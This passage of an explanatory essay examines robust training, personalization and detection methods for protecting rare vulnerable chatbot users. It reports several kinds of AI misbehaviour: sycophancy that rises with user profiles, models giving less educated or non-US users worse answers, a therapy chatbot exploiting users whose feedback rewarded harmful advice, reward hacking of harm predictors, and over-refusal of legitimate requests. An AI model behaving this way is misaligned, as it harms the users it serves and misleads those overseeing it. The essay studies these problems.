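If a constant fraction $\nu$ of a group's users stays each round and $b_k$ newcomers join, the group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$ users. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a month, and 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay from one month to the next. The first group settles at 10,000 users and the second at 5,000. A developer who retrains the model on their data then gives the second group a third of the weight instead of half. That raises the second group's loss, so more of its members leave.

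Hashimoto and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can happen even to groups that start out equal. Two groups of 1,000 users at first received almost equally accurate predictions. Small random differences in accuracy then made one group shrink slightly, and each round of ordinary retraining widened the difference. After 500 rounds the smaller group had nearly vanished from the data. With DRO, both groups survived and accuracy for the smaller one stayed at about 80%.

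Their uncertainty set contains every population $Q$ that is close enough to the data $P$. They measure closeness by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared amount by which the ratio of the two populations' probabilities differs from 1:

$$D_{\chi^2}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}-1\right)^2\right]\le r$$

The radius $r$ sets how robust the training is. In practice, an example adds nothing to the training objective if its loss is below some threshold, and otherwise adds the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 1, examples with losses of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 would add 0, 0.04 and 0.36.

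If a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ guarantees that the group's average loss is no higher than the worst-case loss that training minimizes. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to the group, only how small it might be. For a group of 20%, the value that Hashimoto and colleagues used in the simulation, the radius is 16. For 0.07% it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.0007}-1\right)^2\approx 1{,}427.6^2\approx 2.04\text{ million}$$

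A much smaller radius is enough. Any kind of example is at most $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group's data as in the whole data. The average of the square of this ratio therefore cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, and the divergence cannot exceed $1/\alpha-1$, which is about 1,428 for a group that makes up 0.07% of the data.

Even the smaller radius allows a huge range of populations. A population made up entirely of some fraction $p$ of the data has a divergence of $1/p-1$. With a radius of 1,428, training must therefore prepare the model for a population made up of any seven in every 10,000 examples. With a radius of 2.04 million, the fraction falls to one in two million. The examples the model handles worst could come from a person in crisis, or they could be typing errors and jokes. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could create examples that look like a badly served minority,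 and they leave open whether any method can protect unknown groups while ignoring such outliers.

They also tested DRO with human users, on a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of the program on 366,361 tweets with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers then each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the program and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate use over time. DRO raised median satisfaction among users of African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for users of Standard American English.

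Users of African-American English were unexpectedly more satisfied than the majority. The workers' comments suggest that people valued correct guesses at slang words more than at common ones, but the training loss gave slang words no extra weight. In this case, the mismatch happened to favour the minority.

### The worst answers, the worst prompts and the worst users

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a simpler measure of the worst cases. It is the average outcome within the worst given fraction of them. Suppose ten conversations have losses of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and 9. The mean is 2, the CVaR of the worst 20% is 6, and the CVaR of the worst 10% is 9. For a random loss $L$ and a fraction $\alpha$, the general formula is

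$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Minimizing CVaR is also a form of DRO. Its uncertainty set contains every population in which no example is more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it is in the data. Any group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data meets this condition, so its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR.

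A developer has to decide what counts as a case. The cases could be the different answers a model might give to a single prompt. They could be prompts, each scored by its average loss over the model's possible answers. Or they could be users, each scored by the average loss, or the total harm, over everything the model has said to that person.

Measuring the worst answers rather than the worst-served users can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose 1,000 people each ask 100 questions, and two models each give 1,000 terrible answers out of 100,000. The first model scatters them at random, so the unluckiest ten people get four or five each. The second gives them all to the same ten people, so every answer those people get is terrible. The worst 1% of answers are equally bad for both models, but the worst-served 1% of users get about twenty times as many terrible answers from the second.

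Most risk-averse training for language models concerns answers or prompts. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, cite suicides, delusions and the manipulation of susceptible users as reasons to stop optimizing the average. In the training they study, a model's answer competes with a rival answer, and the usual aim is to maximize the average probability that people prefer the model's answer. They replace this average with a measure of risk, which a developer can apply to the prompts, the model's own answers, groups such as annotators, or the rival answers. In their main experiments, they apply it to the rival answers, so an answer scores badly if some plausible rivals beat it decisively, even if it wins on average.

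The researchers trained models on a public dataset of paired answers labeled for helpfulness and harm. An answer won only if one language model ranked it above a competitor's and another scored it as safer. On the worst 12.5% of randomly chosen prompts, their best risk-averse model won 37.1% of the time, against 27.1% for the ordinary version. It was trained with entropic risk, which gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. A version trained with CVaR won 36.8%, but on prompts involving the most severe harms it won 56.5%, slightly below the ordinary version's 57.2%. The test had only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% were about a dozen, and the standard deviations were around ten points.

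Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in how often the judge preferred the risk-averse models' answers. They also tried group DRO, grouping by harm severity, and it performed somewhat worse than their main method. None of these experiments measured outcomes for different kinds of user. A question about roulette odds would probably never appear among the worst prompts, because an accurate answer suits nearly everyone who asks, so this kind of training would not account for the recovering gambler. The framework could use groups of users instead of levels of severity, but only if a developer knew which users belonged together and how each answer affected them.

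### What it costs to protect a very small group

Assigning users to groups is hard in the cases that matter most. Someone in a first manic episode may not know it, and a label based on a diagnosis would be sensitive medical information. An automatic detector would make many mistakes. About 61% of the people flagged by the hypothetical detector in the first section would be flagged wrongly, so group DRO would mainly optimize for people outside the group it was meant to help.

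Even with correct labels, there would be very little data from a small group. In Group Robust Preference Optimization, a comparison from a group with 0.07% of the data comes up about once in 1,429 draws and then counts 1,429 times as much. This weighting is right on average, but it makes training extremely uneven. With 128 comparisons in each batch, about 91% of batches would include nobody from the group. In the other batches, one person's choice would usually outweigh everyone else's once the group's weight became substantial.

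The weights are just as unstable. Ramesh and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 for DPO on their artificial data. With that step size, a single comparison with a loss of 0.7 from the tiny group would multiply its weight by $e^{500}$, leaving every other group with practically no weight. A far smaller step size, such as the 0.0000005 they used with Gemma-2B, avoids the jump but makes the weights adapt slowly. Their mathematical guarantee, which covers simple cases such as training only a model's last layer, also requires more steps when the smallest group is smaller. The number of steps grows in proportion to $N/N_g$ for that group, so, other things being equal, a group of 0.07% would need about 170 times as many steps as one of 12%.

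Collecting more data from the group would help most. If its members supplied 10% of the comparisons, the scaling factor would fall from 1,429 to 10. But the developer would have to find them first, and if only a few dozen people agreed to take part, the model might learn their individual quirks instead of what the group has in common.

Protecting the worst-served group can also make the model worse for most people. In the example of the risky plan, the majority's loss rose from 0.61 to 0.69 for the sake of 0.07% of raters. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the worst group counts:

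$$\min_{\pi}\ \Big[(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g(\pi)+\chi\max_g L_g(\pi)\Big]$$

The $\mu_g$ are fixed weights, which could be the groups' shares of the data. With $\chi=0.1$, the small group in the example would have about a tenth of the total weight, and the reward gap would fall from 0.845 to 0.57 instead of to zero. Once $\chi$ exceeds about a third, the result matches full group DRO. A developer who sets $\chi$ is deciding how much priority the worst-off should get. Ramesh and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

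DRO can even produce a worse model than ordinary training. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a different danger, that the reward model is wrong about what people prefer on average. They trained a small chat model on one reward model and measured its improvement with a second, which they treated as the truth. The best improvement under standard DRO was 0.79. Two common methods without any robustness, Proximal Policy Optimization and Group Relative Policy Optimization, reached 1.20 and 1.27. (The second shares its initials with Group Robust Preference Optimization but is otherwise unrelated.)

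The reason is that this kind of DRO maximizes the lowest reward the model might receive, so it hedges against errors regardless of which answer is probably best. Suppose three possible answers have estimated rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the errors in these estimates could add up to 1. If the model always gave the first answer, its true reward could be as low as 0. Standard DRO therefore gives the first two answers equally often, even though the first has a higher estimated reward.

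Wang and colleagues instead propose minimizing regret, the gap between the model's reward and the reward of the best possible model under the same errors. In the example, a model that minimizes regret gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. In their experiment, training on regret improved the model by up to 1.43, more than any other method that they tried.

Their uncertainty set contained no groups, so their result doesn't show that protecting groups of users makes a model worse. But similar reasoning applies to a group that looks badly served only because its members are hard to predict, as in the earlier example of workers' incomes. Group DRO will keep prioritizing such a group long after the model's predictions for it can no longer improve.

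### When the worst-served users want a harmful answer

More data, better labels and a better-chosen uncertainty set would solve many of these problems, but they would not help if the loss measured the wrong thing. Every method in this section that trains on preferences counts a group as badly served when the model doesn't give its members what they choose. This is reasonable for a preference minority, such as blind users who want longer descriptions of images. But when users approve of harmful answers, the training can make the model serve them worse.

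Suppose most people choose the reply that validates the risky plan with probability 0.3, and otherwise choose the reply that questions it. The 0.07% are now people in manic episodes, who choose the validating reply with probability 0.9. Ordinary training gives the questioning reply a reward 0.845 higher, and the finished model questions the plan almost every time. Under group DRO, the two groups' losses are equal at $q=0.5$, so both replies get the same reward and the model validates the plan half the time.

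The numbers exactly mirror those in the first example, where group DRO helped a minority that wanted caution. Nothing in the preference data distinguishes the two cases. The same step is good in the first case and dangerous in the second because of what happens to people after they read the reply, which the loss doesn't include.

If everyone likes praise, group DRO doesn't add to the danger, but it fails to correct it. Suppose the majority chooses validation with probability 0.7 and users in a manic episode choose it with probability 0.9. At $q=0.7$, the majority's loss is 0.61 and the manic users' loss is 0.44. By this measure the manic users are the better-served group, so group DRO puts all the weight on the majority, and the model continues to validate the plan.

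Group Robust Preference Optimization puts the group label in the prompt, which could make the outcome even worse. The model would no longer need to compromise between the groups, so it could learn to praise risky plans whenever the label indicated mania and to question them otherwise. Williams and colleagues produced this kind of targeting with simulated users.

A developer also cannot rely on susceptible users to leave a product that harms them. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that people stay in proportion to how well the system serves them, but someone whose delusion a chatbot confirms may stay longer than anyone else. In a hypothetical case, 0.07% of newcomers are susceptible in this way, and 99% of susceptible users stay from month to month, compared with 90% of other users. Susceptible users' share of all users would settle at about 0.7%, ten times their share of newcomers. The feedback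 loop that removes dissatisfied minorities from the data would then give more weight to the approval of users the model was harming.

A suitable loss would have to measure harm. As before, let $h(y,u)$ be the expected harm of answer $y$ to user $u$. For a group $g$, the average harm from a model $\pi$ is

$$H_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(y,u)\big]$$

Some of this harm would occur whatever the model answered. Following Wang and colleagues' idea of regret, a developer could subtract the lowest level that any model could achieve for that group, $H_g^*$, and keep preferences for the part of the objective that concerns ordinary helpfulness:

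$$\min_{\pi}\ \Big[(1-\chi)\,L_{\text{preference}}(\pi)+\chi\,\max_{g}\big(H_g(\pi)-H_g^*\big)\Big]$$

In the example, suppose that financial ruin follows for one in 50 manic users if the model validates the plan, and for one in 500 if it questions the plan. Always validating then causes 0.018 more cases of ruin per manic user than necessary, while always questioning causes no excess cases. The worst-group term now pushes the model towards questioning the plan, however much these users approve of praise.

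The measure of harm must include the harm of withholding help. Otherwise a model that refused to answer would count as the safest, even if it gave no help to a person planning suicide. The measure must also take the user into account. A harm score based on the text alone, like the one Horwitz and colleagues used, would be the same for the reply about the restaurants whether the user was a healthy entrepreneur or someone who hadn't slept for a week.

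Evidence of real harm, such as clinicians' judgements, is scarce, so the developer would probably train another model to predict $h(y,u)$, and training could exploit that model's errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, when the true improvement from Group Relative Policy Optimization peaked at 1.27, the gain on the training reward was 2.80. A chat model could similarly learn to lower its predicted harm, for instance by adding a standard warning to every reply, without making any manic user safer. The developer would need to keep checking the predictor against new evidence about real people, especially in the groups with the least data.

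## Adapting answers to each user, and where that fails

Ordinary training and group DRO both produce one model whose answers are a compromise between people who need different things. Personalization could avoid this compromise by adapting a model's answers to each user, based on known or inferred information about them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one. A single reward model satisfies neither, but a model with information about each user could satisfy both.

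Let $w(y,u)$ again stand for how good answer $y$ is for user $u$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_y w(y,u)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_y\ \mathbb{E}_u\big[w(y,u)\big]$$

The left side is average welfare when each user gets the answer best for them, and the right side is average welfare when everyone gets the same answer. In the earlier example of the warmer update, a developer could give the warmer replies to the 999,300 users who benefit and keep the old replies for the 700 in a manic or psychotic episode. Nobody would be worse off, so this would be acceptable under the sum of welfare, the Priority View, maximin and limited aggregation, whatever the value of $h$.

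The argument assumes that the model can identify which user it is talking to and that it chooses answers by what is good for that user rather than by what the user approves of.

### Ways to adapt

Users can describe themselves, either in the conversation or on a settings page whose text the product adds to every prompt. A product with memory automatically stores facts from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones before a new question. A developer can also train a classifier to infer a trait that the user never mentioned, such as age. These methods all leave the chat model unchanged.

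Other methods add a component trained for the individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) lists several, including giving each user a small set of extra parameters and routing each person's messages among specialized modules. Another option is a personal reward model, which splits an answer's score into a part everyone shares and a part specific to one user. The system can then draft several answers and send the one that scores highest for that person.

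Personal reward models need data, but most people rate few answers. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts existing users' preferences into a limited number of prototypes and uses these when a new user has given little feedback. This should work well for people with common tastes, but a user unlike any of the prototypes would get answers suited to someone else.

### Learning one person's taste from a few ratings

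Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, instead train a reward model to be easy to adapt. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling, the reward for user $i$ is a weighted sum of a few base reward functions $\phi_k$ that all users share:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

In the main experiments $K$ is 2, so learning a new user's taste means learning two numbers. Each round of training goes as follows:

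1. Pick a few users and give each of them the same starting weights $w_0$.
2. Take a tenth of each user's comparisons, and move that user's weights one step in the direction that reduces the Bradley-Terry loss on them.
3. Measure the loss $L_i$ of the adjusted weights on the rest of the user's comparisons.
4. Change $w_0$ and the base functions so that the losses in step 3 fall.

Training therefore looks for starting weights that become accurate after very little feedback. For a new user, the system only has to adjust the weights using the comparisons that person has supplied. Suppose the starting weights are 1 and 0.5, and the user picks a reply that scores one point lower than its rival on the first base function and two points higher on the second. The reward gap is $-1\times 1+2\times 0.5=0$, so the model gives this choice a probability of 50%. An update with a step size of 0.2 changes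 the weights to 0.9 and 0.7, which raises the gap to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

Step 4 gives more weight to users whom the model still predicts badly. It minimizes

$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)L_i$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss among the users in that round and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight rises around it. If $\tau$ is 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, a user with a loss of 1.1 gets a weight of 0.73 and a user with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.40. This resembles a softened form of CVaR in which the cases are users.

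Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries chose between models' answers. They kept 1,287 users, with an average of six conversations each. The method predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a single reward model without personalization. Some of that gain seems to come from a newer underlying model, since the method scored 64.9% with the older one that most of the other methods used. On a dataset of Reddit summaries with 100 training comparisons per user, the method scored 69.6% and the single reward model scored 67.8%.

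Among the tenth of PRISM users with the worst predictions, accuracy was about 38%, which is worse than guessing. Chance probably explains part of this low accuracy. If true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would score about 43%. Giving extra weight to hard-to-predict users raised accuracy for the worst tenth by less than one percentage point.

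*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit. The researchers split each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero. This changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on Community Alignment, a dataset in which the 200 users they studied had a median of 225 comparisons each. Adapting to a new user from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than not adapting. The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. For artificial users with conflicting tastes, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for shared weights.

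Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the published code for an earlier method. The code formatted rejected answers with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify them by their punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%. People may still differ in ways these datasets and methods don't capture, but personal reward models have so far added little to a good shared one.

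Better data wouldn't make a personal reward model safe for everyone. A model that perfectly predicted each user's preferences would give blind users the longer image descriptions they want, but it would also choose praise for a manic user's restaurant plan more reliably than a less accurate model would. Protecting susceptible users requires knowing what could hurt them.

### What models do when they know who is asking

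Facts about a user's circumstances have a much larger measured effect than learned tastes. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduced PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios across seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. In one scenario, a person asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love, and a profile describes the person as 23 and anxious. A profile can have ten attributes, such as age, profession, mental health and history of self-harm. Six models answered each question with and without the profile.

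The profiles raised the average rating from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, and every model improved. The rating combines sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user. An answer written without the profile can hardly score well on fit, so part of the gain comes from how the rating is defined. The size of the gain is still good evidence that models can use facts about a user when they have them.

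Wu and colleagues also built an agent that asks for the missing facts. It works out in advance which user attributes matter most for each type of question, asks about those first, and answers once it judges it has enough information. It raised safety scores by up to 31.6% while asking 2.7 questions on average.

Models rarely ask users for missing personal details unless prompted to. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that process images, including GPT-5, on photographs paired with questions. Each user had a profile that made the obvious answer risky, such as a nut allergy in someone asking about a picture of baklava. Without the profile, the models answered directly 86% to 99% of the time, and none scored above 2.6 out of 5. Their scores rose substantially when they received it. The tone of the picture also affected the scores more than the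 tone of the words, so a cheerful photograph could make a model less cautious about a worrying message. However, all the scenarios were risky by design, so a model that asked about allergies before every remark on food would do well on the test even though it would annoy nearly everyone.

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a harsher test, in which models were given the user's profile outright and scored on whether they refused requests that were dangerous for that person. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, pairs 157 profiles of medical conditions and criminal records with 1,507 such requests. It also includes 429 requests from people with harmless profiles, which a model should fulfil. In the first version of the study, 18 models refused an average of 18.6% of the dangerous requests. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but also refused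 about 30% of the requests it should have fulfilled. The published version covers 20 models and again concludes that models fail to act safely by this standard.

These models are now old, and the score is hard to interpret because only refusal counts as safe. To get a perfect score, a model would have to refuse to help a person who had disclosed their depression buy the ingredients for a margarita. In another request, a person with an eating disorder asks how long someone can go without food. Gently asking how they are eating might be better than refusing, but that reply could count as a failure if the judge decided that it fulfilled the request. The low average does show that models seldom changed their decision because of the user's profile, even when it included the relevant fact.

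The same problem occurs in real conversations. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. For 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of the answers in those conversations twice, once without and once with a profile of what the user had revealed.

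About a quarter of the conversations that seemed safe without the user's profile were rated high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. Reading a list of illnesses may make a judge more likely to rate a conversation as dangerous, which could exaggerate the effect. But with the profile, the judge also changed 6% to 10% of its high-risk ratings to low-risk. In the dangerous cases that the researchers examined, ChatGPT usually had the information it needed. It adapted its tone and content to the user but did not add a warning or suggest seeing a doctor.

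### Finding the few who need protection

When a user hasn't revealed the danger, the product has to detect it. Suppose a detector for signs of psychosis or mania has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of the people who show them, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of everyone else. If 0.07% of users show such signs, the probability that an alarm is right is

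$$\frac{0.0007\times 0.95}{0.0007\times 0.95+0.9993\times 0.01}\approx 0.062$$

Among a million users, the detector correctly flags 665 people, misses 35, and wrongly flags 9,993, so only about 6% of its alarms are right. With 1.2 billion weekly users, it would produce about 12 million false alarms a week. For half of its alarms to be right, it would need a specificity of about 99.93%.

OpenAI describes this as a tradeoff between precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the system catches. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," the company writes. How many it should tolerate depends on what the system does after an alarm. In this case there are about 15 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile if it helps a person at risk at least 15 times as much as it harms a person flagged by mistake. A slightly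 more careful reply, or a question about how the user has been sleeping, could easily meet that condition, but locking the account or calling the police would be much harder to justify.

Requiring a second detector to agree would make alarms more reliable. If both detectors had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, an alarm from both would be correct about 86% of the time. In practice they would often make the same mistakes, because a novelist writing in the voice of a deluded character could easily trigger both.

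Developers already use this kind of inference on a large scale to predict users' ages. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, the signals include when a person uses ChatGPT, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave at signup. If the system classifies a user as a minor, ChatGPT blocks content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and depictions of self-harm. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age with a selfie. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change, so an account may later move from the adult version to the teenage one.

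OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often these predictions are wrong. Age is also much easier to detect than mania. If 10% of accounts belonged to minors, a detector with the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in 91% of its alarms. Age changes slowly and predictably, and an adult can prove it in a minute with a selfie, which can't show whether someone is in a manic episode. So even if age prediction works well, that is little evidence that a developer could detect a rare and temporary state of mind.

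### What users leave out, and what changes

A benchmark profile contains everything relevant, but people asking for help often leave out important details. They may be embarrassed or not realize that the details matter, and a person in a first manic episode may feel better than ever and see nothing to report. *Safe for Whom?*, a study of health and financial advice, therefore also tests prompts with only the details that people say they would disclose. The model can fill some of the gaps by asking questions. This works for allergies, which people know about and readily mention, but less well for a gambling addiction that the user is hiding or a delusion that the user takes for fact.

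Memory helps only if the user has revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of health conversations that came after such a conversation ranged from 19% in Nigeria to 60% in Brazil. In the rest, the model had no such history to use, which engineers call the cold start problem. This could be serious here, because a crisis may be why someone first opens a chatbot.

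Old information causes the opposite problem. The user who wanted to sell the family home two weeks after a bereavement needs caution for a short time, and a model that still mentioned the death a year later would be tactless at best. A history of bipolar disorder, however, stays relevant for decades. A memory system would have to distinguish facts that expire from those that don't, and detect when a long-standing user who has always written calmly begins to write differently. A profile that describes this person as level-headed could delay recognition of a first episode.

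People who know their own risks can avoid some of these problems. Someone with bipolar disorder could, while well, describe the early signs of an episode and ask the model to be wary of large financial plans whenever those signs appear. These instructions, like a gambler's request never to discuss betting, don't require the model to guess at a diagnosis, and users give them when their judgement is sound. They don't help people who don't yet know they are at risk.

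### The risks of being recognized

A system that protects people with a mental illness by identifying them has to infer something close to a diagnosis, and often store it. At the error rates above, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 people in every million as showing signs of psychosis or mania. An employer, insurer or hostile relative who obtained the records could use them to harm the user, whether or not the label was right. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's own device, expire, or remain under the user's control. Each option also reduces safety. Expiry would erase a user's history of bipolar disorder along with the record of a bereavement, and a user in a manic episode could delete the entry meant to protect them.

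Stigma can also affect the model's answers. If a user once mentioned depression, the model may treat every later question as a symptom. The user may then hide things from it, which would leave it with less information about the people that adapting answers is meant to help.

Models don't always use what they know about a user to that user's benefit. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested how three leading models' answers varied with the user's English proficiency, education and country of origin, using two datasets that measure truthfulness and factual accuracy. The models disproportionately refused to answer, or gave inaccurate or untruthful answers, when users had weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States.

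This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model learns from its training material how different kinds of people write and what kinds of answer tend to follow. It may reproduce those patterns when it recognizes a similar user. Training on users' approval adds a stronger incentive. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a therapy chatbot learned to exploit the 2% of users whose feedback rewarded harmful advice. A developer who adds a vulnerability label to a model's memory therefore needs to check how the label affects its answers, for example by asking the same question with and without the label and seeing whether the answer becomes more careful, less accurate or more flattering.

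### How a profile can increase flattery

Sycophancy is the best documented of these effects. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trace it through three stages of a model's development and use. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the model should have corrected or qualified the claim.

The researchers began with three datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of crowdworkers' judgements, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. That gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, voters in Chatbot Arena still favoured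 the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore depends a good deal on who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge.

Next, the researchers deliberately chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They had a language model write grading rules for these values and trained a small model on the resulting grades. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." Models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rules.

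Personalization had the largest effect that one study measured in finished models. Researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to get the model to agree with a particular fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't explain the increase. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

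Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who signalled that they didn't want disagreement, compared with 14% from people open to it. Someone with a firm delusion would probably be in the less open group. The people were fictional and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Results varied widely between models, which suggests that developers can do much to reduce the effect.

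*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes a related danger, that personal memories can lead a model to interpret a harmful request as legitimate. PENGUIN, however, found that profiles made answers safer. These results are compatible because the studies gave models different information and measured different things. PENGUIN's profiles list facts that bear on risk, such as a history of self-harm, and it rates answers higher when they take those facts into account. The Meta study tells the model who a person is, then measures whether the model will contradict them.

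Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a product may need to summarize a profile differently, or leave it out, when the user needs correcting. For the user with the restaurant plan, the product could keep the note about two earlier manic episodes and remove the one about admiring bold entrepreneurs.

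## What disability ethics says against designing for the average

Personalization starts with a standard answer and adjusts it for people who differ from the standard user. Many disability scholars object to the standard itself. They expect a system designed around typical people to keep failing everyone else, however many adjustments its designers add. How far this objection applies to chat models depends partly on what a disability is.

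### Three models of disability

*Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) compares three models of disability and shows how each would lead an AI designer to build something different. In the medical model, a disability is a fault in a person's body or mind, and the right response is to treat it. In the social model, associated with the British sociologist Mike Oliver, an impairment becomes a disability only when buildings, products and customs make no allowance for it. On this view, stairs disable a wheelchair user, and a ramp removes the disability without changing the person. In the relational model, from the American scholar Alison Kafer, disability arises in the relationships between people and institutions. Kafer agrees that barriers matter, but her model better accommodates people who also want treatment for pain or illness.

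Three designers could read the same medical records for different things. The first would extract conditions and impairments. The second would look for what patients can't do and what in their surroundings prevents them. The third would look for the support patients need.

To help chatbot users with bipolar disorder, a designer who followed the medical model would build a detector for mania and refer users to a doctor. One who followed the social model would look for the problem in the product, which is available all night, flatters people and ends its replies with questions that invite another message. One who followed the relational model would ask users what help they already have and whom they would want involved in an episode. None of these approaches is enough alone. A detector doesn't fix a product that makes mania more dangerous, and a user may still be manic after the designer has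 removed every harmful feature. Critics of the social model, some of them disabled, make a similar point about chronic pain, which no change to a building will cure.

### An argument against the average

The most sweeping case against averages in AI comes from a researcher who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto. Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues in four steps:

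1. People's needs form a dense centre surrounded by a thinly populated edge.
2. Disabled people's needs lie towards the edge, where people differ from one another as well as from the average.
3. Even data that include disabled people in proportion to their numbers therefore give them no statistical power, and a system trained on those data sides with the average.
4. When companies and regulators assess such a system, they dismiss harm to disabled people as anecdotal and insignificant beside the benefit to the majority.

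The first step is based on decades of asking people what they need in order to thrive. In University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, Treviranus describes plotting the answers as a "human starburst", with 80% of the points in the central 20% of the space. The sample wasn't random, because these were people Treviranus happened to meet. But an ordinary bell curve would produce the same pattern. If needs varied along such a curve in two dimensions, the central circle containing 80% of people would have a fifth of the area of the one containing 99.97%. The premise is therefore plausible even without the interviews.

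Few people may be typical in every way. If people have ten independent kinds of need, and 80% of people are typical in each, then only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, are typical in all ten. This strengthens the objection to designing for an average person, but it weakens the contrast between a well-served majority and an excluded minority, because most people would be atypical in at least one way.

The second step is true of disabled people as a whole but less true of particular groups. Treviranus claims in *We Count*, a conference talk, that the only characteristic disabled people share in the data is their distance from the mean. But most blind people who use a screen reader need text descriptions of images, and captions help many deaf viewers. A developer can learn these shared needs in the usual way, given enough examples.

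The third step is to decide how many examples are enough. This depends on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of users overall, but to 20% of a group that makes up one user in 1,000. A test on 10,000 users would include about ten members of the group. At the usual 5% significance level, at least three of them would have to receive harmful answers before the tester could conclude that the group was worse off. The chance of that, and so the test's power, is only 32%. A test that samples groups in proportion to their size would therefore usually miss a fourfold difference in the rate of harmful answers.

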